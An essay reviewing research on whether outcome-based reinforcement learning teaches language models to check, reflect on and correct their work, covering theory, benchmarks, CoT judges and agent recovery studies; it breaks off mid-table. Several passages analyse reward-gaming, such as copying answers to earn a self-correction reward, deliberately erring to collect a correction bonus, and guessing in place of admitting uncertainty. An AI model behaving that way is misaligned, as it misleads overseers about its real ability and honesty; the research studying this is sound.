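Suppose that a model checks its work in 500 of 1,000 attempts. If 300 of the checked attempts succeed, against 250 of the others, ρ is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Checking occurs in 50% of all attempts but 54.5% of the successful ones, so training on the successes makes it more common. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the expected change in the model's preference for a skill is proportional to:

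P(picked, given success) × (1 − P(picked)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

The sign depends on the last factor, so training favours the skill when ρ is above 1 and discourages it when ρ is below 1. The other two factors affect how fast the model learns. If the model always or never picks the skill, there is nothing to compare, so its preference does not change.

Training recovers the correct sequence of steps with high probability if, at every step, the right skill's ratio exceeds 1 by at least a fixed margin and every wrong skill's ratio is below 1. These conditions must hold for every version of the model that picks the right skills at least as often as the initial model did. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length. Training also needs more updates when the margin is small or when the model rarely picked the right skills before training.

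Some problems have a large margin. If each wrong step halves the chance of success, a model is twice as likely to succeed after a right step as after a wrong one, however long the chain is. Other problems have almost no margin. In one of Barzilai and colleagues' examples, a model must find which bits in a string contribute to a result that is either +1 or −1. If it selects the wrong set of bits, it still gets the right answer half the time, so being right about one bit helps only if it is right about all the others too. With 20 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin is about two in a million.

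The base model also matters. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model appends two digits. Writing 1 twice always succeeds, writing 2 twice succeeds only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers always fail. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability 0.2 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds 20% of the time, whenever it writes 1 again. If its first digit is 2, it writes 2 again 80% of the time and half of those answers succeed, so its success rate is 40%. The success rate after 1, the correct first digit, is therefore 0.5 times the rate after 2, so training discourages starting with 1.

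For any starting probability q, the same calculation gives a ratio of 2q ÷ (1 − q), which exceeds 1 only when q is above one third. Below that threshold, the model converges on always writing 2 and succeeds half the time, although a perfect strategy was available from the start. This happens because a correct first step earns little credit when the model is unlikely to follow it with a correct second one.

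Easier training problems can help, because the model has fewer steps to get right before it earns a reward. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, by Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), analyses a puzzle in which a model starts somewhere on one of two chains of points and has to name that chain's endpoint. The model can follow the chain directly, or wander back and forth until it happens to reach the end, and a reward for the right endpoint does not penalise wandering. They proved that a very simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models, still learns the direct route if enough of its training puzzles start near the end. If every puzzle starts far away, training barely changes the model for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

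They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on the hardest problems, level 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. It still solved 91.6% when the mix stopped at level 10, so what it learned carried over to harder problems. In a version where each problem had a single chain of dependencies, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then calculated forwards along it, even though the outcome-based training had not scored any of these steps.

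### Whether scoring each step would make learning easier

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step scores by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. They therefore question the common view that learning from outcomes must be much harder. The proof assumes a fixed collection of attempts, each labelled only with its total reward, and requires that the collection cover the relevant situations well enough. The learner estimates a reward for every step so that the estimates add up to the recorded totals, then learns from them as if someone had scored each step.

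The method could fit an attempt's total while misjudging its steps, for example by overrating one step by 0.5 and underrating the next by 0.5. But if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes and continue in different ways, an error that varied with the route would make some of the totals wrong. Jia and colleagues use this constraint to show that the errors stay small over whole attempts.

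Text generation makes the coverage condition much harder to meet. When a model writes token by token, its situation at any point is the entire text so far, so two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the data then has to cover whole chains instead of individual steps, which can be an exponentially stronger requirement.

Their result also defines the outcome as the sum of the step rewards. If the step scores measure soundness, a reward for right answers does not fit that definition. For instance, striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, through an invalid step, so it would score well on the answer and badly on the steps. More data of the same kind would not remove that disagreement. The result is about how much data a learner needs to maximise a given total, and it leaves open whether that total rewards sound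 reasoning.

Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to learners that gather new attempts as they go. They found a method that learns efficiently from outcomes under a related coverage condition. They also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward when the learner receives only outcome scores, but polynomially when it receives a score for each step. How much a learner loses by having only outcome scores therefore depends on the problem.

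### Whether the reasoning improved in practice

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem's prediction by comparing Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was made from it by outcome-based reinforcement learning. They introduced CoT-Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that a judge accepts. The judge, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, gave three verdicts on each chain of thought. The researchers reported results for three criteria, under which reasoning was accepted if at least one, most or all of the verdicts were favourable.

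With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts rose. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more persuasive, because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets of maths problems, and the trained model did no better than the base model on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

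Wen and colleagues also followed their own training run. The share of right answers with approved reasoning rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. After 180 steps, the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still had flawed reasoning. This may be because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is right, so nothing discourages flawed reasoning that still reaches the right answer.

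All of these results depend on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the same 8-billion-parameter judge on 720 correct solutions and altered copies of them. It accepted 90% of the originals and 92% of the copies in which they had changed a number midway through the reasoning. When they changed only the final answer to a wrong one, the judge still accepted 71% of the copies. Two larger judges rejected most of the wrong answers but also missed the altered numbers. The researchers did not check by hand that every altered number mattered to later steps, so some changes may have been trivial.

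The judge may still detect larger flaws. In one solution from Wen and colleagues, the base model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square but still reached the right answer, and the judge flagged the assumption. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that, with 64 attempts, requiring judges to approve the reasoning lowered older models' scores by an average of 19.7 percentage points, but newer models' scores by only 4.1. CoT-Pass@K results therefore give some support to the claim that training reduced gross flaws, but much less to the claim that the remaining chains were sound.

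A later experiment shows how much the comparison depends on how the base model is run. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) used a different judge, cross-checked against a second one, on 50 hard problems with 192 attempts each. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 10% without its thinking mode, which produces a longer chain of thought, and 50% with it. After reinforcement learning, it scored between 46% and 60%, depending on the training run and the mode. Turning on the thinking mode therefore produced most of the apparent gain over the base model's 10% without further training.

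Results from models that work with images as well as text are less favourable to the theorem. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that RLVR raised average answer accuracy across five benchmarks but did not change the share of responses that combined a right answer with reasoning consistent with it. As accuracy rose, so did the number of responses whose reasoning did not support the answer.

### What checking needs in order to pay

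The same analysis applies to metacognitive steps such as checking. Suppose that a model drafts an answer and then either submits it or checks it first. Checking helps when it catches a wrong draft and the model repairs it. It does harm when the model talks itself out of a right one. Checking gains an advantage if:

share of drafts that are wrong × share of those caught × share of caught errors repaired > share of drafts that are right × share of those spoiled

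In these invented examples, checking always catches half of the wrong drafts and spoils 5% of the right ones:

| Problems | Success without checking | Caught errors repaired | Success with checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 50% | 67% | 1.12 |
| Hard, with poor repairs | 60% | 10% | 59% | 0.98 |
| Easy | 95% | 50% | 91.5% | 0.96 |

If the model repaired its mistakes well, outcome-based training would favour checking only on the hard problems. With poor repairs, it would discourage checking, even though the model still detected half of its mistakes. Barzilai and colleagues' weak base model had the same difficulty. A good step earns credit only if the model can make use of it, so detecting mistakes earns no reward unless the model can also correct them.

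Several other conditions have to hold. The model must check its work in some attempts and not in others, so that training can compare the two. Its first drafts must be wrong often enough for checking to matter, and there must be no shortcut that earns more reward than checking. The written check must also affect the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy can rise on tasks that a model can solve without its chain of thought. If the model has already settled on its answer, a check written afterwards cannot change it, so the check has a ratio of 1.

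Learning when to check is harder still. If half of the problems are hard and half are easy, as in the first and third rows of the table, a model that never checks gets 77.5% right, one that always checks gets about 79%, and one that recognises the hard problems and checks only those gets 81%. The reward favours selective checking over always checking, but by less than two percentage points. If the training set contained only the hard problems, these two policies would earn the same reward, and the model would have no incentive to learn which problems to check.

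Developers can strengthen the incentive by making checking the task. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether other solutions are right, and rewards only the final verdict. The model is more likely to reach the right verdict if it finds the faulty step in a solution, so training reinforces the search for faulty steps without anyone labelling them. A model trained this way would still need to apply the skill to its own drafts.

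A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else favours guessing over declining to answer, no matter how accurately a model recognises that it is likely to be wrong. "I don't know" always gets 0, while even a wild guess sometimes gets 1.

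## Whether training adds strategies or selects among existing ones

Outcome-based training can reinforce checking only if the model sometimes checks its work. Researchers therefore argue about where a trained model's strategies come from, and they often mix up three claims: that training creates a strategy the base model lacked, that it makes an existing strategy more frequent, and that it teaches the model when to use an existing strategy.

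Suppose that a base model checks its work in 20% of its attempts, and that half of its problems are hard:

| | Checks on easy problems | Checks on hard problems | Checks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After training that makes checking more frequent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After training that teaches when to check | 0% | 40% | 20% |

Counting checks before and after training would detect the change in frequency, but detecting the change in timing requires counting them separately for easy and hard problems. To show that training created the strategy, one would need a base model that never checks, which is difficult to establish because a language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens. A strategy that appears once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of turning up in 1,024 attempts and a 0.2% chance in a training group of 16, so in practice,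 calling a strategy "absent" means that it is too rare to find.

### Which problems a model can solve at all

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for new abilities by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts on maths, code and problems with images. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

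In one run, the researchers followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on competition maths:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became far more likely to succeed on a given attempt, while the set of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model favour reasoning paths that the base model already produces. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

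Some of the base models' successes could be luck, which is why Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six they could judge. One chain that they print as correct is for a problem about what the residents of a town own. The base model calculates a negative number of residents, rejects this as impossible and starts again. It then arrives at 900 = 1924, rejects that too and tries another approach, which gives the right answer, 73. The answer is partly luck, because the model adds up one total as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. Even so, the base model rejected impossible results and changed its approach before any RLVR.

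At large k, pass@k also reveals little about whether a model knows when to use each strategy. Suppose a model knows two methods, and each solves only the half of the problems that the other cannot. If the model picks a method at random for each attempt, it solves 50% of problems with one attempt and 99.9% with ten. If training teaches it to pick the right method every time, it solves 100% with either one attempt or ten. The two models score almost the same at ten attempts, although only one has learned which method each problem needs. The results from Yue and colleagues are therefore evidence against training creating new strategies, but not against it teaching a model when to use the ones it has.

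### Four habits of reasoning

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) counted strategies directly in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same training, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

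The researchers used another model to look for four behaviours in the chains of thought:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is failing
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into parts
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed more of all four behaviours than Llama before training began. To test whether this explained the gap, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when the priming solutions displayed the behaviours but were all wrong. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%. Llama had lacked the behaviours, and neither correct examples nor longer responses could substitute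 for them.

When researchers primed a model with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent but suppressed backward chaining and subgoal setting. This fits the analysis by Barzilai and colleagues, in which a step becomes more frequent only if attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that do not. That comparison also depends on what else the model can do. When the researchers instead primed a model with backtracking and just one of the two suppressed behaviours, that behaviour survived training.

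Counts of written behaviours can miss checks that a model makes without writing them out. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, for instance that a product was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. It wrote fewer verification sentences, but it must still have had some way of detecting when a combination worked.

### Learning when to use a strategy

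*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes an experiment that separates timing from frequency. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11 with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. In half of them, the model receives a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In the other half, it receives the result instead and has to find the starting number. The model can solve both types with either of two strategies, reasoning forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, but forward reasoning suits the first type and backward reasoning the second.

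The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked examples that used one strategy or a random mixture of both. They then applied GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, and tested the models on new problems with six to nine operations:

| Strategies in the worked examples | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
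| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both forward and backward reasoning learned to match the strategy to the problem within about 40 training steps. The model that had seen only forward reasoning stayed at about 11% on problems that suited backward reasoning, because it had no better strategy to switch to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in any run.

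When they also trained the mixed model on sets in which 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, its use of forward reasoning rose to about 90% of responses. The model had learned to use each strategy where it fitted, but someone who only counted the responses could conclude that training had made it favour forward reasoning in general. The growth of backtracking in other models may have a similar explanation.

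Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for this kind of learning inside models of up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, based on the model's activations. For each category they found a steering vector, a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to the base model's activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, and wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, the trained model's activations determine which steering vector to add.

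For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models while steering only 5–12% of tokens. On a set of school-level word problems, the largest base model scored 69.5%, its hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. For four other models, trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, and that imitation adds new ones.

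The choice of category mattered, because picking categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs. However, the researchers had optimised the steering vectors to reproduce the trained model's tokens, so the vectors may supply more than a signal about timing. The largest model's hybrid also recovered only 60% of the gap on a harder set of maths problems, so training may also have made other changes. The low figure for imitation could mean that the steering vectors failed to capture what those models had learned.

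In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on school-level arithmetic. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, unlike in the larger models that Yue and colleagues studied. At each checkpoint, the researchers planted errors in correct solutions and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect the errors from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no significant trend. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer token but close to chance at the reasoning steps.

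This suggests that training changed how the model produced its answers without improving its internal detection of mistakes. The evidence covers one small model, simple arithmetic and a gain of 3.3 percentage points. The first checkpoint also came 200 steps into training, so any earlier change would not appear. A probe can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it. A model could learn to act on the same error signal more often, which would improve its control without changing the probe's score.

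### Strategies that the base model lacked

The best evidence that training adds strategies comes from models whose pretraining is completely known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on a puzzle in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters. In the pretraining data, each step applied one rule. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model only for a correctly formatted solution that reduced a long string to the right letter. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time would not fit within the model's limit of 256 tokens.

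At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. A program classified every step, showing that the model had learned to combine rules in a single step. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", and the trained model turned "bae" straight into "a". It also learned to apply two independent rules at once. Although the reward did not check intermediate steps, these shortcuts were valid, and the model reused them on later problems.

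A comparison model trained to imitate only its own successful attempts picked up many more invalid shortcuts than the model trained with GRPO. Imitation copies any bad step in a successful attempt, whereas GRPO also penalises steps that are common in failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when it simplified logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found compressed solutions that the starting version rarely produced in 1,024. In both cases, the models combined rules they already knew, but a combination can still be a new strategy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning taught a model that knew two functions separately to apply one to the output of the other. The model could then handle longer combinations, and carried the ability over to another task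 whose individual skills it knew.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models learned to chain three to five problems together only if the worked examples had included chains of two. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for such conflicts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a combination if complete solutions sometimes appear in the model's attempts. In Qu's experiments, models that could reliably perform every component still failed to improve when no complete solution appeared, but they improved substantially after a modest amount of training on combined examples.

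A teacher can supply correct solutions that a model fails to find itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on 20 worked solutions per round to problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new reasoning therefore came from the teacher. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that accuracy on problems requiring a qualitatively different approach stayed near zero after reinforcement learning in most settings. There is thus good evidence that training can create new combinations of known steps, but weak evidence that it can create approaches that share little with what the model could already do.

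### Why selection counts as metacognition

Even if the sceptics are right that outcome-based training only selects among strategies a model already has, it could still teach metacognition, because choosing between object-level strategies is itself metacognitive in Johnson and colleagues' sense. Their cardiologist, Daphne, already knows how to consult a colleague, and she uses metacognition when she recognises that this patient calls for it. The mixed model in *Select and Improve* learned a simple version of that skill from a reward that depended only on its answers.

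*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from agents, which are models that act in several turns and see the result of each action. The researchers put a base model and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers planted an error in the previous step, the trained model's actions were better in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases, and it went on to complete the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the base model. Training with a reward for finishing the task had taught the model to recover from mistakes without improving its ordinary steps.

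One could object that choosing a strategy does not always involve monitoring. The mixed model could follow a fixed rule, such as working backwards whenever the starting number is missing, without assessing how its reasoning is going. In Nelson and Narens's terms, that would be control without monitoring. Recovery from errors comes closer to combining the two, because the right action depends on what has gone wrong, although an agent may learn of its mistake from the environment rather than detect it on its own.

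Selection also requires that a strategy already appear in some of the model's attempts. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification are infrequent even in large collections of mathematical web text, and that Llama made little progress until they added examples of such behaviours. A metacognitive strategy that people rarely write down could stay too rare in a model's attempts for any outcome reward to reinforce it.

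The strategies a model learns to select can also depend on its training conditions. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained agents' advantage over the base models shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. A habit of making mistakes and then repairing them works only if turns remain for the repair, and it is dangerous when an action, such as a bank transfer, cannot be undone.

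## Reflection and self-correction

Self-correction means detecting an error in one's own work and repairing it, which Nelson and Narens call monitoring and control respectively. Reflective wording, such as "wait, let me check", may accompany self-correction, but a model can also write it and then repeat its mistake, or repair a mistake without writing it. Comparing a model's answers before and after it reflects helps to distinguish self-correction from reflective wording alone. Self-correction turns wrong answers into right ones and leaves right answers alone, whereas a model that revises indiscriminately also makes right answers wrong.

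### The "aha moment"

In one transcript, R1-Zero interrupts itself with "Wait, wait" and calls this an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1* uses the same phrase for a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" during training. The training did not directly reward reflection, but reflective words became five to seven times as common over the run, and "wait" spiked after about step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself. However, at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and responses became much longer. The higher limit may explain some of the extra reflection.

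DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already used the language of reflection. When Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 competition maths problems in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, its responses included "aha" and "wait". In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote that it was overthinking and started again. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

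Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, the word appeared about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining. The rate rose to 4 per thousand after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces, and outcome-based reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to 12. The word stayed almost absent in 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that began from models lacking it, but accuracy across the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Other reflective openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not take its place. Large gains from outcome-based training therefore don't require reflective wording, although those models may have checked their work in ways that a word count misses.

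Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" signals an actual error. They gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either intact or with one arithmetic error added, and recorded whether it wrote the word within the next two sentences:

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The trained model raised more false alarms, but it also became better at distinguishing errors from correct steps. This is good evidence that a reward for final answers can strengthen monitoring, at least for simple arithmetic errors in a model that already had a habit of monitoring. The test did not measure whether the model then corrected the error.

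The same kind of reward can also remove reflective wording. When Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to open sentences with "wait" and then trained it with their own version of GRPO, the word disappeared within 400 steps while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

A few months before R1, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to train self-correction directly (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*). In their set-up, a model answers a maths problem, reads an instruction saying that there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge that for itself. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it corrected about 10% of its wrong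 answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Rewarding a model when its second answer is right doesn't ensure that it learns to correct itself, because two different policies can earn the same reward. Suppose one model gets 50% of first answers right and fixes enough of the rest to reach 70%, while another gets 70% right on the first attempt and copies every answer. Both earn an average reward of 0.7, although only the first model corrects itself. Kumar and colleagues argue that the difference matters on new problems, because a large model can learn to give good first answers to its training problems but will make mistakes on unfamiliar ones that copying can't fix.

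The model's accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon learned to give the same answer the second time in most cases. This behaviour tends to persist because a model that rarely changes its answers produces few successful corrections for training to reinforce.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, counters the collapse in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the base model. It therefore has to earn more by improving its second attempts. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also receives a bonus:

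bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

The multiplier α is positive and ideally greater than 1. With α set to 2 as an illustration, the totals for the two attempts are:

| First answer | Second answer | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The reward is higher for correcting a mistake than for answering correctly twice, so in principle it could teach a model to make mistakes on purpose. The results show no sign of this. First-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%, and second-attempt accuracy reached 64.4%. The 4.4-point improvement between attempts fell to 2.6 points without the bonus for corrections and to 2.2 without the first training stage.

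Most of the model's improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which it did on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% afterwards. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. These corrections are the better evidence of self-correction, because a model that always copied its first answer would also never make a right answer wrong, but they remained uncommon. Still, Kumar and colleagues changed how the model revised its work using a bonus that depended only on whether the two answers were right, without scoring any of its reasoning.

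DeepSeek's R1 models, which came out four months later, reflected within a single chain of thought instead of making a separate second attempt. The same two policies are still possible, since a model can find the answer first and then add an empty check. Later researchers went back to rewarding reflection explicitly. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) fine-tunes models on their own successful critiques and then rewards reflections that work. It reports better self-correction, but models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little from the fine-tuning, and some models tried to correct steps that were already valid.

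### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models, from 7 billion parameters to the 685 billion of an updated DeepSeek-R1. They used another model to find every point in a chain of thought where a candidate answer appeared, and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections on five sets of maths problems left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

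These figures resemble what the copying policy would produce, but they don't prove that the models did no real checking. Most first answers to the easier problems were right, and a sound check should confirm a right answer. The method also misses any mistake a model fixes before reaching its first complete answer.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues tested what models learn from examples full of reflection. They cut worked solutions off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two small models on the same number of tokens of each kind. Training on six-candidate solutions gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on one-candidate solutions, mainly because the models got the answer right the first time more often. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflection for only 0.3.

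A model can also reflect by abandoning its method partway through. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set out a formal definition of an "aha moment" at a given point in training. It has three conditions:

- at every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the problem was below a set threshold
- at every earlier checkpoint, the model rarely changed strategy on that problem
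- at the current checkpoint, attempts that include a change of strategy succeed more often than attempts in general

Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, and collected over a million chains of thought on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o, used as a judge, labelled 6.31% of them as containing a change of strategy. Cases that met the full definition were rarer, at 1.79%.

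Changing strategy seldom helped. On maths, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of attempts with a change of strategy and 32.7% of those without. The gap is partly because models change strategy more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, it shrank to about 8 percentage points. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy did harm, since a model may change strategy because an attempt is already going badly.

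Reconsideration was more useful when the model was prompted to do it. The researchers gave the smallest model each problem again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 32.2% to 40.6% across all attempts. The gain was larger for the fifth of attempts with the highest entropy, where the model had spread its probability most widely over possible next tokens. The model could evidently improve many of its answers but did not do so unprompted.

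The prompt did not make the model good at telling which answers needed changing. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong, which was 23% of each group. Accuracy still rose because about two-thirds of the original answers were wrong. An external rule that triggers reconsideration only at high entropy supplies some of the monitoring that the model did not use by itself.

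*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested reflection on a task that has explicit rules but, unlike a maths problem, no single correct answer. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to provide new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. A question failed if, for example, it copied an existing test item. After a failure, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again.

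The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Of 567 new attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as before, about 10 points more than expected by chance. The chance rate was itself high, at about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Asking for a replacement without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, which suggests that much of the improvement came from having another try. Other language models judged the questions and agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact rates are uncertain. In one transcript, o4-mini restated the rule against copying test items, but misclassified a well-known riddle about lily pads as not being a test item and used it. It made the same choice when it tried again.

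### Recovery on long tasks

One could reply that most of these models are small or old. SCoRe's Gemini model dates from 2024, and the largest model that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained had 8 billion parameters. Newer models also work as agents on tasks with dozens of steps, where an uncorrected mistake can ruin every later step.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. Human annotators marked the first step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and that led away from a solution. After such a mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. They never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of runs, and they noticed it without an error message or other outside sign in only about one run in seven.

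The environment made a large difference. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of those tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. On tasks in a computer terminal, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. A high recovery rate can therefore come from good feedback, and noticing a mistake is often not enough to repair it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, likewise concludes that success depends increasingly on the software around the model, including how it catches failures.

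Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, separated detection from repair in agents that operate desktop applications. They took runs that had failed, replayed each one to a point at or after the decisive mistake, and let the same model continue. It continued once without help, once after a warning that there was an earlier error, and once after a hint giving the error's location and type:

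| Model | Recovered without help | With a warning | With the location and type |
|---|---|---|---|
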